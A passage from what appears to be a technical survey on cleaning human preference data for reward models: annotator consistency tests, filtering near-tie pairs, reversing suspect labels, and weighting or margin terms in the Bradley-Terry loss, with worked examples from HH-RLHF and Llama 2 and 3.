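so the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between people is

(W − B) / (1 − B)

Across several pairs, W and B are averages. Suppose two people agree on 55% of a set of weak pairs. If each person agrees with their own earlier answer 85% of the time, the share of disagreement that comes from people having different leanings is 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%. If self-agreement is only 60%, that share is 11%, and most of the disagreement comes from people answering inconsistently.

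Zhang and colleagues report no repeated labels, so W is unknown for their datasets. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a W of 68.0% but no B, because each participant judged different pairs. That W may understate stability, because a repeat counted as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response again. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent without having reversed their choice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, reports that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four other language tasks.

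Survey researchers have long argued about what it means when people change their answers to the same question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many people who answer questions about policy have no real attitude towards it. Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could account for nearly all the inconsistency. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, a more recent talk, also concludes that people have stable preferences but make errors when they report them.

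The dispute matters for a reward model because averaging more labels will recover a preference that people report with random errors, but not one that doesn't exist. Repeating the question once won't settle which is the case. Zaller and Feldman (1992) add that a researcher can't distinguish a change of mind from random fluctuation with only two answers, although they cite longer studies in which almost all the instability was random.

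### Tests to build into data collection

Repeating items is the most informative test and need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. Without this gap, annotators may remember their first answers and look more consistent than they are. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. The researchers suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this gives only a rough score for each person. For someone who is consistent 70% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

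Swapping the order of the responses shows whether annotators favor a position on the screen. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses in reverse order, and on average over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. That rules out a strong overall position bias in that dataset. Weak pairs need a separate check, because an annotator who sees little difference between the responses has more reason to choose by position.

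Rewording the prompt tests whether an annotator's choice depends on phrasing. Some annotators should see the original prompt twice, to show how many answers change without any rewording. The reworded prompt must ask for the same thing as the original. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" adds a criterion.

If a dataset records who labeled each pair, researchers can test whether annotators have stable differences in taste without collecting new labels. If people differ in how much detail they like, those who choose longer responses more often in one half of their pairs should also do so in the other half. MultiPref's 189 annotators judged an average of 225 pairs each. If their true rates of choosing the longer response had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rates in the two halves would correlate at about 0.8. A correlation near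 zero would be evidence against stable differences in taste for length. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found persistent individual habits among the four annotators in each of two language datasets, but neither dataset involved choosing between AI responses.

Offering a "no preference" option helps identify near-ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had two groups of annotators judge 209 pairs with "same quality" as an option. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner. With a forced choice, some of those pairs would have looked like outright disagreements. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, are more common when the models are closely matched.

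But annotators have different thresholds for calling a tie. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), agreement on whether a pair was a tie was barely above chance (kappa = 0.073). Ties should therefore be excluded from W and B, because otherwise a stable difference in thresholds will look like a difference in preference.

Researchers also disagree about whether such options invite people to avoid effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments, which found that omitting the option did not make survey answers less consistent over time and that people who put in little effort were especially likely to choose it. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested the option on 4,810 people online. The option mattered mainly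 on less prominent issues and for less informed respondents, and generally moved estimates of opinion by one to three points. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) argues that "unsure" answers are a useful sign of ambiguity, although its annotators labelled images of digits. A sensible compromise is to offer "about equally good" and "can't judge" as separate options, and to check whether a few annotators account for most of the uses.

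Asking people to explain their choices is less reliable. HelpSteer3's annotators wrote a short justification for each preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues). But in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and some praised the rejected response. Annotators may therefore think of their written reasons only after choosing.

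### What consistency checks miss

A consistent answer can still be wrong. Errors that most annotators share raise both W and B, so only someone who verifies the answer will find them.

Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each can apply their meaning consistently, so the disagreement looks like a conflict of values even though a clearer instruction might remove it. To detect this, the researchers recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike answer a particular item differently.

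### From test result to cause

A developer can diagnose types of pairs more reliably than individual ones. For 5,000 labels, ten people could each judge 250 weak pairs twice, several days apart, with the order of the responses swapped on a random half of the repeats. The developer can group the pairs by type, such as factual questions, refusals and differences in length, and then work through these steps for each group:

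1. **Look for labels that are demonstrably wrong.** Have a qualified person check factual claims, and look for annotators who contradict themselves, for example by scoring A above B and then choosing B. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly treats logical inconsistencies as errors and keeps them separate from differences in judgment. These labels are mistakes.
2. **Look at ties and order effects.** If most annotators choose "about equally good", the pairs are probably near-ties. If choices change more often when the order is swapped than when it stays the same, position is influencing the labels.
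3. **Compare W with B, leaving out ties.** If W is barely higher, the annotators have few stable differences. Ask people who know the subject to judge the pairs. If they consistently prefer the same response, the original annotators lacked an opinion or the knowledge to form one. If they also find the responses about equal, the pairs are near-ties.
4. **If W is well above B, clarify the instructions and collect new labels on some of the pairs.** If the split disappears, people were interpreting the criteria differently, and the instructions need rewriting. If the split remains and the same people divide in the same way on similar pairs, these are diverging pairs.
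5. **If the split remains but the prompt has several reasonable readings, add a sentence saying what the user meant.** If annotators then agree, they disagreed about the request and not about what makes a good answer. The original pair still records a real ambiguity, because future users will write the same prompt without the extra sentence.

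## Discarding weak pairs

Discarding weak pairs is the simplest of the four treatments because it shortens the dataset without changing the loss or the model. Researchers disagree about which pairs to drop. Some teams remove the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, others remove those whose labels a model contradicts, and one team keeps only the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps. All report gains over training on the full dataset.

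### The procedure

1. Score every pair, preferably with reward models that did not train on it.
2. Sort the pairs by score. If the dataset mixes different kinds of pair, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, sort each kind separately so that the cut doesn't change the mix.
3. Choose several cuts, for example dropping the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
4. Train a new reward model on each reduced dataset, starting from the original checkpoint. A model that continues from the scoring model keeps whatever it learned from the discarded pairs.
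5. For each cut, train another reward model on a random sample of the same size, and compare the two with a model trained on all the data. Use one set of prompts to pick the best cut and a different set to report how well it does.

The random sample is necessary because discarding weak pairs raises the average strength of the preferences but also shortens training and can change the mix of responses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies a method that trains policies on pairs whose rubric scores differ by at least a set minimum. Raising that minimum from one point to five reduced the selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs in which a teacher model wrote the winning response also rose, from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. If the policies trained at these two minimums differ, the cause could be the stronger preferences, the 82-fold reduction in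 data, or the larger share of wins for the teacher.

### Signed and absolute filters

A signed filter ranks pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score and drops the lowest-ranked pairs, whose labels contradict the model's scores or barely agree with them. An absolute filter ignores the label and drops pairs whose two scores are close together.

Signed filters mainly remove suspected mistakes and absolute filters mainly remove suspected near-ties, so the two can make opposite decisions about the same pair. In the ten-model ensemble described earlier, an HH-RLHF pair about a running routine had a mean gap of 0.0027, and one about studying for a test had a mean gap of −5.86. A signed filter that cuts at zero keeps the running pair and drops the studying pair. An absolute filter that cuts at 1 drops the running pair and keeps the studying pair, even though all ten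 models scored the studying pair's rejected response higher.

The choice matters even more when people really disagree. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that each offer a brief answer and a detailed one, with one label per pair, and 70% of people prefer the detailed answer. About 700 labels will favour detail and 300 will favour brevity. An accurate reward model scores the detailed answer ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher in every pair, so the signed gap is 0.85 on the 700 pairs and −0.85 on the 300. A signed filter that cuts at zero deletes all 300, and the next reward model trains on 700 labels that appear unanimous, with no opposing labels to limit the gap.

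An absolute filter measures a gap of 0.85 on all 1,000 pairs, so it keeps or drops both sides of the 70/30 split together. If it keeps them, the next model learns the same split. If it drops them, the next model has to infer the value of detail from other pairs.

An absolute filter treats the two sides equally only if the scoring model did not train on the pairs, because training moves each gap towards the label. If memorisation shifts every gap by 0.5 in the label's direction, the 700 majority pairs have gaps of 1.35 and the 300 minority pairs have gaps of −0.35. An absolute filter with a cutoff of 1 then removes all the minority labels and none of the majority labels, just as the signed filter did.

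### Testing an absolute filter

Lin and colleagues tested an absolute filter on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They set aside 40,000 of the 160,000 HH-RLHF training pairs for the policy stage and trained a reward model on the rest. They scored those same training pairs with this model, sorted them by the absolute gap between the two responses' scores, and retrained on the top 40% to 90%, keeping the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant. For comparison, they trained on random samples of equal size. They then trained a policy against each reward model, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers to 512 test prompts with the responses that annotators had originally chosen.

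| Model | All data | Best random sample | Best filtered set | Share kept by the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The figures are the policies' win rates. The filtered sets beat the best random samples by 6 to 9 points, so using less data can't explain the gains. With 512 prompts, each difference has a sampling error of about 4 to 6 points. The improvement over the full data is therefore clear for the two larger models but uncertain for OpenLLaMA, where it is 5 points.

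The table probably overstates the gains somewhat, because it shows the best of several cuts, chosen using the same prompts that produced the win rates. Mistral's win rate was 4.5 points higher with a random 60% of the data than with all of it. A random sample has about the same share of bad labels as the full data, so this difference gives some idea of how much luck and picking the best result can add.

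Using GPT-4 to judge the policies may also bias the results towards the filter. As noted earlier, GPT-4 agrees with the original labels far more often on pairs with a large gap, so keeping only those pairs moves the training labels towards GPT-4's preferences. The reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels was similar with and without the filter.

Lin and colleagues report that keeping 50% to 60% of the data gave the best trade-off and that results declined as they cut towards 40%. They suggest that the remaining pairs were so consistent that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. The exception was OpenLLaMA, which did best at 40%, the smallest share they tried, so an even smaller share could work better for it.

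### Does the derivation condemn near-ties?

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for dropping small gaps. Let p be the share of people who would prefer the chosen response, and g the model's reward gap. With many labels per pair, training would minimise the expected loss:

−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

With one label, it minimises −log σ(g) instead. The two losses differ by (1 − p)·g, so the mean squared discrepancy over the dataset is the average of (1 − p)²·g². Lin and colleagues write this average as a product:

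[Var(p) + (1 − mean of p)²] × mean of g²

The part in brackets equals the mean of (1 − p)², which shrinks when p is high and consistent across pairs. They conclude from this that pairs with large, consistent gaps are better for training.

But the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. Here they are tightly linked because the same derivation sets p equal to σ(g). A pair with a higher p has a larger g², so one factor grows as the other shrinks.

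Keeping the two together gives a different result. If the model is accurate, g equals ln(p/(1 − p)), and each pair contributes

(1 − p)² · ln²(p/(1 − p))

A pair's contribution is zero at an even split because the loss is the same whichever label the pair receives. It is 0.026 at 60/40, peaks at about 0.078 near 78/22, and falls to 0.048 at 90/10. These values apply when the label matches the majority. If labels can go either way, the average contribution becomes p(1 − p)·g², which is also zero at an even split but peaks near 92/8.

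The derivation therefore gives no reason to remove near-ties that the model scores accurately. A near-tie can do harm if the model overfits its label. For example, an evenly split pair with a gap of 2 contributes 1.0, about 13 times the earlier peak, but an absolute filter keeps it because its gap is large.

Label quality is a more likely explanation for the improvement in win rates. GPT-4 disagreed with more than half of the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps, so dropping these pairs may have helped by removing arbitrary or mistaken labels.

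### Removing labels or reversing them

A developer who suspects that a label is wrong can reverse it instead of discarding the pair. Yeh and Li compared removal with reversal in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Some methods flag a label when GPT-4o, an ensemble trained on the dataset, or a committee of six outside reward models contradicts it. Others rely on the prompts or on how predictable the responses are.

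Yeh and Li mostly tested these methods by training policies directly on the pairs with DPO, which uses the same log loss as a reward model but replaces the reward gap with

β · [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

Here π and π_ref are the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. In most tests, the policy was Llama 3 8B, and a separate reward model supplied the gold reward, a more trusted score for the policy's answers. The table shows the average gold reward for two signed filters.

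| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee contradicts | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove the lowest ensemble gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reverse those labels | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs by committee majority was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the gold reward on all four datasets. It also raised the reward in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. With four other base models, it raised the reward in every test on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both contain harmful requests, but in only three of eight tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

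Removing the pairs with the lowest gaps, as scored by the ensemble, was less reliable. Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and concluded that the best cut was between 20% and 30%. Yet the gold reward rose in only 6 of the 16 combinations of dataset and cut. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings, every cut lowered the gold reward, and larger cuts lowered it more. With two other reward models as judges, the gap filter did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets.

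The benchmark's other measure, the win-tie rate, looks more favourable, but it counts ties as successes. It is the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged that a policy trained on cleaned data beat or tied with one trained on the uncleaned data. If a third of comparisons are ties, two equally good policies will each have a win-tie rate of 67%. Removing the 20% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest gaps gave a win-tie rate of 68%, even though the gold reward fell from 4.11 to 3.89.

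The gold reward has a weakness too, because reward models did both the cleaning and the judging. Yeh and Li picked their committee from the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models there shared a base model or had very similar training data. The judge was not on the committee, but it may have favored the same kinds of responses. It is somewhat reassuring that, in a small check on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, human judgments of the policy from the committee-cleaned data agreed well with GPT-4o's.

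Yeh and Li's tables also don't include random subsets for comparison. This matters because one of the 13 methods didn't use the labels at all, kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, and still raised the gold reward on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.72. That gain may have come from better prompts or from the much shorter training run. Without a random sample of the same size, we can't rule out that some of the committee's gain also came from training on less data.

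### When reversing a label helps

Reversing a label helps only if the other response was better. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 it hadn't. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses were often generic or made up, so neither label would have been much use.

In early 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues got a better result from reversing labels. Reversing the labels on the fifth of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest gap made those pairs useful for training. When they trained on the whole dataset with the suspect labels reversed, accuracy was stable on both the original validation labels and GPT-4's labels, whereas standard training fluctuated on GPT-4's. GPT-4 also judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on helpfulness.

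Yeh and Li used nearly the same measure on the same dataset and found that reversal lowered the gold reward from 6.00 to 5.25. Part of the difference may come from how they trained. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen responses in the cleaned dataset, so reversing a label also trained the model to imitate a response that an annotator had rejected. A reward model learns only from the comparison, so a mistaken reversal may do less damage to it.

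The accuracy of the reversals matters more. If 60% of the reversed labels are right, 100 reversals leave 60 correct labels and 40 wrong, a net gain of only 20. If 92% are right, the net gain is 84. Removing the pairs instead adds no correct labels, but it can't introduce new mistakes.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports both situations. As described earlier, people agreed with only about 60% of the reversals that two older reward models proposed. The Skywork team then built a more careful process for a pool of 40 million pairs:

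- People verified a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools to check facts and code.
- Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.
- The team trained one reward model on the language models' labels and a second on the human-verified labels alone.
- For the remaining pairs, the team kept a label if the second model agreed with it and either the first model or the language models did too. It tried reversing the labels that failed.

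Annotators who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. In a test on an early version of the data, removal raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 72.2 to 79.0 after eight rounds, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, the score reached only 74.2 with removal and 74.5 with the reversed pairs added, and adding them lowered the score in six of the eight rounds.

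These results support reversing labels after careful human verification, but mainly when a machine made the mistake. The team handled all pairs with original human labels in the earlier steps, so the 86% and 92% figures come from pairs that people had not originally labelled, where reversing the machine's label doesn't override anyone's opinion.

### The information in a near-tie

Committee votes and human checks of reversed labels don't show whether a developer should remove near-ties. Djuhera and colleagues argue for removing them because they lower the signal-to-noise ratio and produce conflicting gradients. Their filter also removed poor prompts and pairs whose rejected response scored higher than the chosen one, so the improvements they report can't be attributed to removing near-ties alone. Conflicting gradients can also be useful because they keep the reward gap between tied responses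 near zero.

Statistics offers an argument for keeping near-ties. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label carries this much information about the true reward gap:

I = p(1 − p)

The Fisher information per label, I, is 0.25 when labels split 50/50, 0.21 at 70/30 and 0.09 at 90/10. The standard error of the estimated reward gap after n labels is 1/√(n·I), so reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 labels on an evenly split pair and 278 on a 90/10 pair. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to choose which pairs to send to annotators, compares lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result gives little insight into how good either player is.

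A reward model also has to learn which features of a response matter. If its score is a weighted sum of features, a pair provides p(1 − p) · d·dᵀ of information about the weights, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. When the responses are nearly identical, d is close to zero, so the pair provides almost no information even when p is 0.5. Both responses in the running-routine pair ask much the same question, so dropping that pair would lose little information.

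A near-tie is more valuable when the two responses are very different. If people split evenly between a thorough answer with one small error and a brief answer with none, the pair shows how much thoroughness makes up for the error. Pairs in which one answer is better in every respect can't show that trade-off.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed gaps between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. They measured these gaps using DPO's implicit reward from a separate, already aligned model. Across four datasets, in both reward model training and DPO, the selected pairs gave better results than the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. Keeping 10% to 15% of the pairs worked best.

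Qi and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that pairs with small gaps produce larger gradients, since the loss multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that rises as the gap falls. But they measure the gaps with the model that selects the pairs, while the weight depends on the gaps of the model being trained. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out that when DPO starts from its reference model, every pair begins with a gap of zero, so all pairs have the same weight. Large gradients aren't always useful either, because mislabelled pairs produce the largest ones. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and leave them out of the argument, but their method ranks the pairs with the most negative gaps first.

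Results on HH-RLHF suggest the opposite. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Label quality may explain the difference. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets have synthetic labels, and one of those is a curated Skywork dataset. If the labels are mostly right, a small gap often marks a difficult pair with a correct answer, whereas in HH-RLHF it often marks a label little better than a guess.

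### When the information argument fails

The formula p(1 − p) assumes that people's choices reflect the true difference between the responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing A are

η + β·Δ

where Δ is the difference a person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give to it (a different β from the one in DPO), and η covers habits such as favouring the first or better-formatted response. A vote can split evenly because Δ is small, which Xing calls "hard because close". It can also split evenly because β is small, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". The two answers about a drug dose that differ by one digit would be hidden if the annotators didn't check the dose.

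A label's information about Δ is β²·p(1 − p). A nearly even split with β at 0.1 provides about 0.0025, while a 90/10 pair with β at 1 provides 0.09, or 36 times as much. If β is zero, the labels look like coin flips and provide no information about Δ, however many the developer collects. Xing also proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate true differences from attention and habit, so a reward gap near zero could reflect either a small true difference or the effects of attention and habit.

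Dropping the existing labels on a hidden pair is reasonable, but dropping the pair itself means the reward model never learns the difference people missed. It is better to have someone qualified judge the pair again. The information argument can also fail for pairs that really are close, if the model memorises individual labels instead of averaging over similar pairs.

### A simulation that replaces pairs

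Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. Part of their evidence is a simulation with a known true reward. They replaced the probability behind each label with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the 16,384 training pairs. Regret, the true reward lost by following the learned model's choices, rose as they altered more pairs.

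This shows that clear pairs are more useful than ambiguous ones, but it doesn't test deletion. The number of pairs stayed the same, so each ambiguous pair replaced a clear one. A test of deletion would alter half the pairs, then compare a model trained on all 16,384 with one trained on only the 8,192 unaltered pairs. The altered pairs also aren't near-ties. Their labels became uninformative but their true rewards didn't change, so they are closer to Xing's hidden pairs.

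Luo and colleagues also prove that regret has a tighter bound when the best response usually wins by a clear majority. In general, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's squared error, so a squared error of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.1. As preferences become clearer, this factor falls towards the squared error itself, 0.001. But deleting near-ties from the training data doesn't make preferences clearer in this sense, because the condition applies to the prompts users will send.

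### Using the responses from discarded pairs

A pair may contain a good response even if the comparison is uninformative. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that pairs with a small gap between the responses can destabilise training with a preference loss but still help when the model learns to imitate the chosen response. Its method, MixDPO, orders the pairs from easy to hard, applies the preference loss to the easy ones and trains the model to imitate the chosen response in the hard ones. MixDPO beat standard DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models.

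A reward model doesn't write responses, so it can't use hard pairs in this way. But a developer who removes near-ties from the reward model's training data can still use the chosen responses to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning, if they are good answers. If both responses are harmful or the prompt is unusable, as in many of the pairs Yeh and Li's committee flagged, the developer should leave the pair out of that stage too.

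## Weighting pairs by strength and adding margins to the loss

A filter either keeps a pair or drops it. A developer who knows how strong each preference is can instead keep every pair and let emphatic choices count for more. The two usual ways of doing this are easy to confuse. A weight w multiplies a pair's loss, while a margin term m reduces the reward gap (chosen minus rejected) inside the loss:

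Weighted loss: −w · log σ(gap)

Margin loss: −log σ(gap − m)

### What each does to the gradient

In standard training, the loss on each pair has a gradient of size 1 − σ(gap) with respect to the gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's. A weight w changes this size to w · (1 − σ(gap)), and a margin m changes it to 1 − σ(gap − m).

| Current gap | Standard push | Weight of 3 | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
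|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Suppose "slightly better" pairs get a weight or margin of 1 and "much better" pairs get 3. With weights, a "much better" pair produces a gradient three times as large as a "slightly better" pair at any given reward gap. With margins, the gradient is only 1.3 times as large at a gap of 0 but 6.6 times as large at a gap of 5. A margin therefore acts mostly on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and keeps widening their reward gaps after standard training would have nearly stopped.

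A weight has its largest effect on pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, and some of those pairs are mislabelled. If a pair is wrongly labelled as a strong preference and its reward gap is −2.2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 2.70 with a weight of 3, and 0.99 with a margin of 3. With a margin loss, this magnitude never exceeds 1.

Giving a pair a weight of 3 is equivalent to putting three copies of it in the dataset. The copies still record only one person's judgment, and a large model may memorise them sooner. Weights can also be based on something other than strength. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies per-example weights to reward models because preference data are noisy and come from many sources. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the "weight" is the probability that the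 label records the true preference, rather than a multiplier. A value of 0.5 therefore makes the pair uninformative, and a lower value reverses its direction.

### How a margin inflates the gap

When many people label a pair, each label for A pushes the reward gap up and each label for B pushes it down. If a share p prefers A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Giving every label the same weight doesn't change this gap, because the weight cancels.

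When people disagree about a pair, weighting by stated strength can make the model favor the response that fewer people prefer. Suppose 60% of people find A slightly better, with a weight of 1, and 40% find B much better, with a weight of 3. The total weight is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the model learns to predict that B wins two times in three. A developer may want strong preferences to count more than mild ones, but the scores then no longer predict how often people choose each response.

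A margin changes the gap even when everyone's preference is equally strong. If the loss applies m to whichever response the annotator chose, the best-fitting gap g satisfies

p · σ(m − g) = (1 − p) · σ(m + g)

With k = p/(1 − p), the solution is

e^g = [(k − 1)·e^m + √((k − 1)²·e^(2m) + 4k)] / 2

For a 90/10 pair and a margin of 1, k is 9 and e^g is 22.2. The gap is 3.10, compared with 2.20 without a margin, which implies that people choose A about 96% of the time. For a 60/40 pair, the same margin raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.73, which implies a 68% preference for A. A margin of 3 raises that to 91%. An evenly split pair keeps a gap of zero.

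The inflation arises because the margin loss leaves some probability unassigned. For two equal responses and a margin of 1, it gives each response a 27% chance of winning. A tie model would assign the other 46% to ties, but these training data contain no ties.

Adding a constant margin to the loss doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between the two rewards, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a common extension that does. In the worked example, the 60/40 pair settles at a gap of 0.73 with a margin of 1.

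The inflation doesn't change ranking accuracy, because the same response still scores higher, but it does affect the policy. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the inflated gap makes the optimal policy about 1,500 times as likely to write A as B, compared with about 58 times at the correct gap. If every pair has the same margin, a developer can use the equation above to recover p from the gap. But this corrects only the comparison between two responses, and policy training uses each response's own score.

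Margins based on stated strength inflate the learned reward gap most on pairs where annotators strongly disagree. If annotators on both sides answer "much better", both labels get a margin of 3, and the gap learned from a 55/45 split implies an 83% preference. Such pairs are not rare, as the MultiPref data showed.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models with margins based on how strongly annotators said they preferred the chosen response. Annotators rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). The researchers tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from strongest to weakest preference) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with held-out labels.

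| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain is about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 annotation batches, so even if this test used all of them, each model's average accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The differences between models are more precise than that because all three judged the same pairs, but the gain is still small. It is largest for the strongest preferences, where Meta's researchers argued that accuracy matters most.

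The margins also pushed the reward scores towards two extreme clusters, as expected from the worked example, and the large margins did so more. The researchers noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change and called for more work on calibration. They also found that the share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings rose sharply from batch to batch as the chat models improved, so more and more pairs received no margin.

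A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. Meta again collected four levels of preference strength, but trained the reward model only on pairs that annotators rated "significantly better" or "better". That left only two levels for graded margins to distinguish.

Llama 3's reward model was also used differently. Meta mainly used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned the language model on the chosen responses and trained it further with DPO. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so wider gaps between them would have done little good or harm. Meta's decision is good evidence that a margin adds little to ranking accuracy when strong pairs are plentiful, but weaker evidence about small datasets or about reinforcement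 learning on the scores themselves.

### Margins from estimated agreement

Many datasets have no strength ratings, so some researchers estimate a margin for each pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and set the margin by how lopsided the votes were. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4, and a 5–5 vote gives 0.

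To test this, they asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, and barely changed (0.802 to 0.799) on the 44 with a single correct answer. With so few pairs, an improvement of 0.05 could be due to chance. The annotators were also guessing at other people's preferences, so the test doesn't compare the model with real vote shares.

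The method has two further problems. First, it gives contested pairs the standard loss and adds a margin only to the others, so the reward model can still learn a large gap between two contested responses from their single label. Second, the formula ignores which response the simulated judges preferred. If all ten contradict the human label, the pair gets the maximum margin in favour of that label.

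A signed margin avoids this second problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues set the margin to their ensemble's mean reward gap, which can be negative. The HH-RLHF pair about studying for a test, with a mean gap of −5.86, would start with a push of only 0.003 unless the developer replaced negative margins with zero. But this approach is still circular, because it judges labels with models that learned from them. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), which also estimates margins without human ratings, concludes that the best margin size is a compromise, because too large a margin penalises subtle differences in quality.

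### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators use rating scales differently, as the earlier comparison of HelpSteer3's vendors suggests. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two preferences and asking which is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the reward model's current score gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. If that margin is 0.8, for example, the loss for A and B is −log σ(gap − 0.8), where gap is A's score minus B's.

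The update treats the weaker pair's gap as a constant because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, the researchers also limit the margin to a fixed range and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

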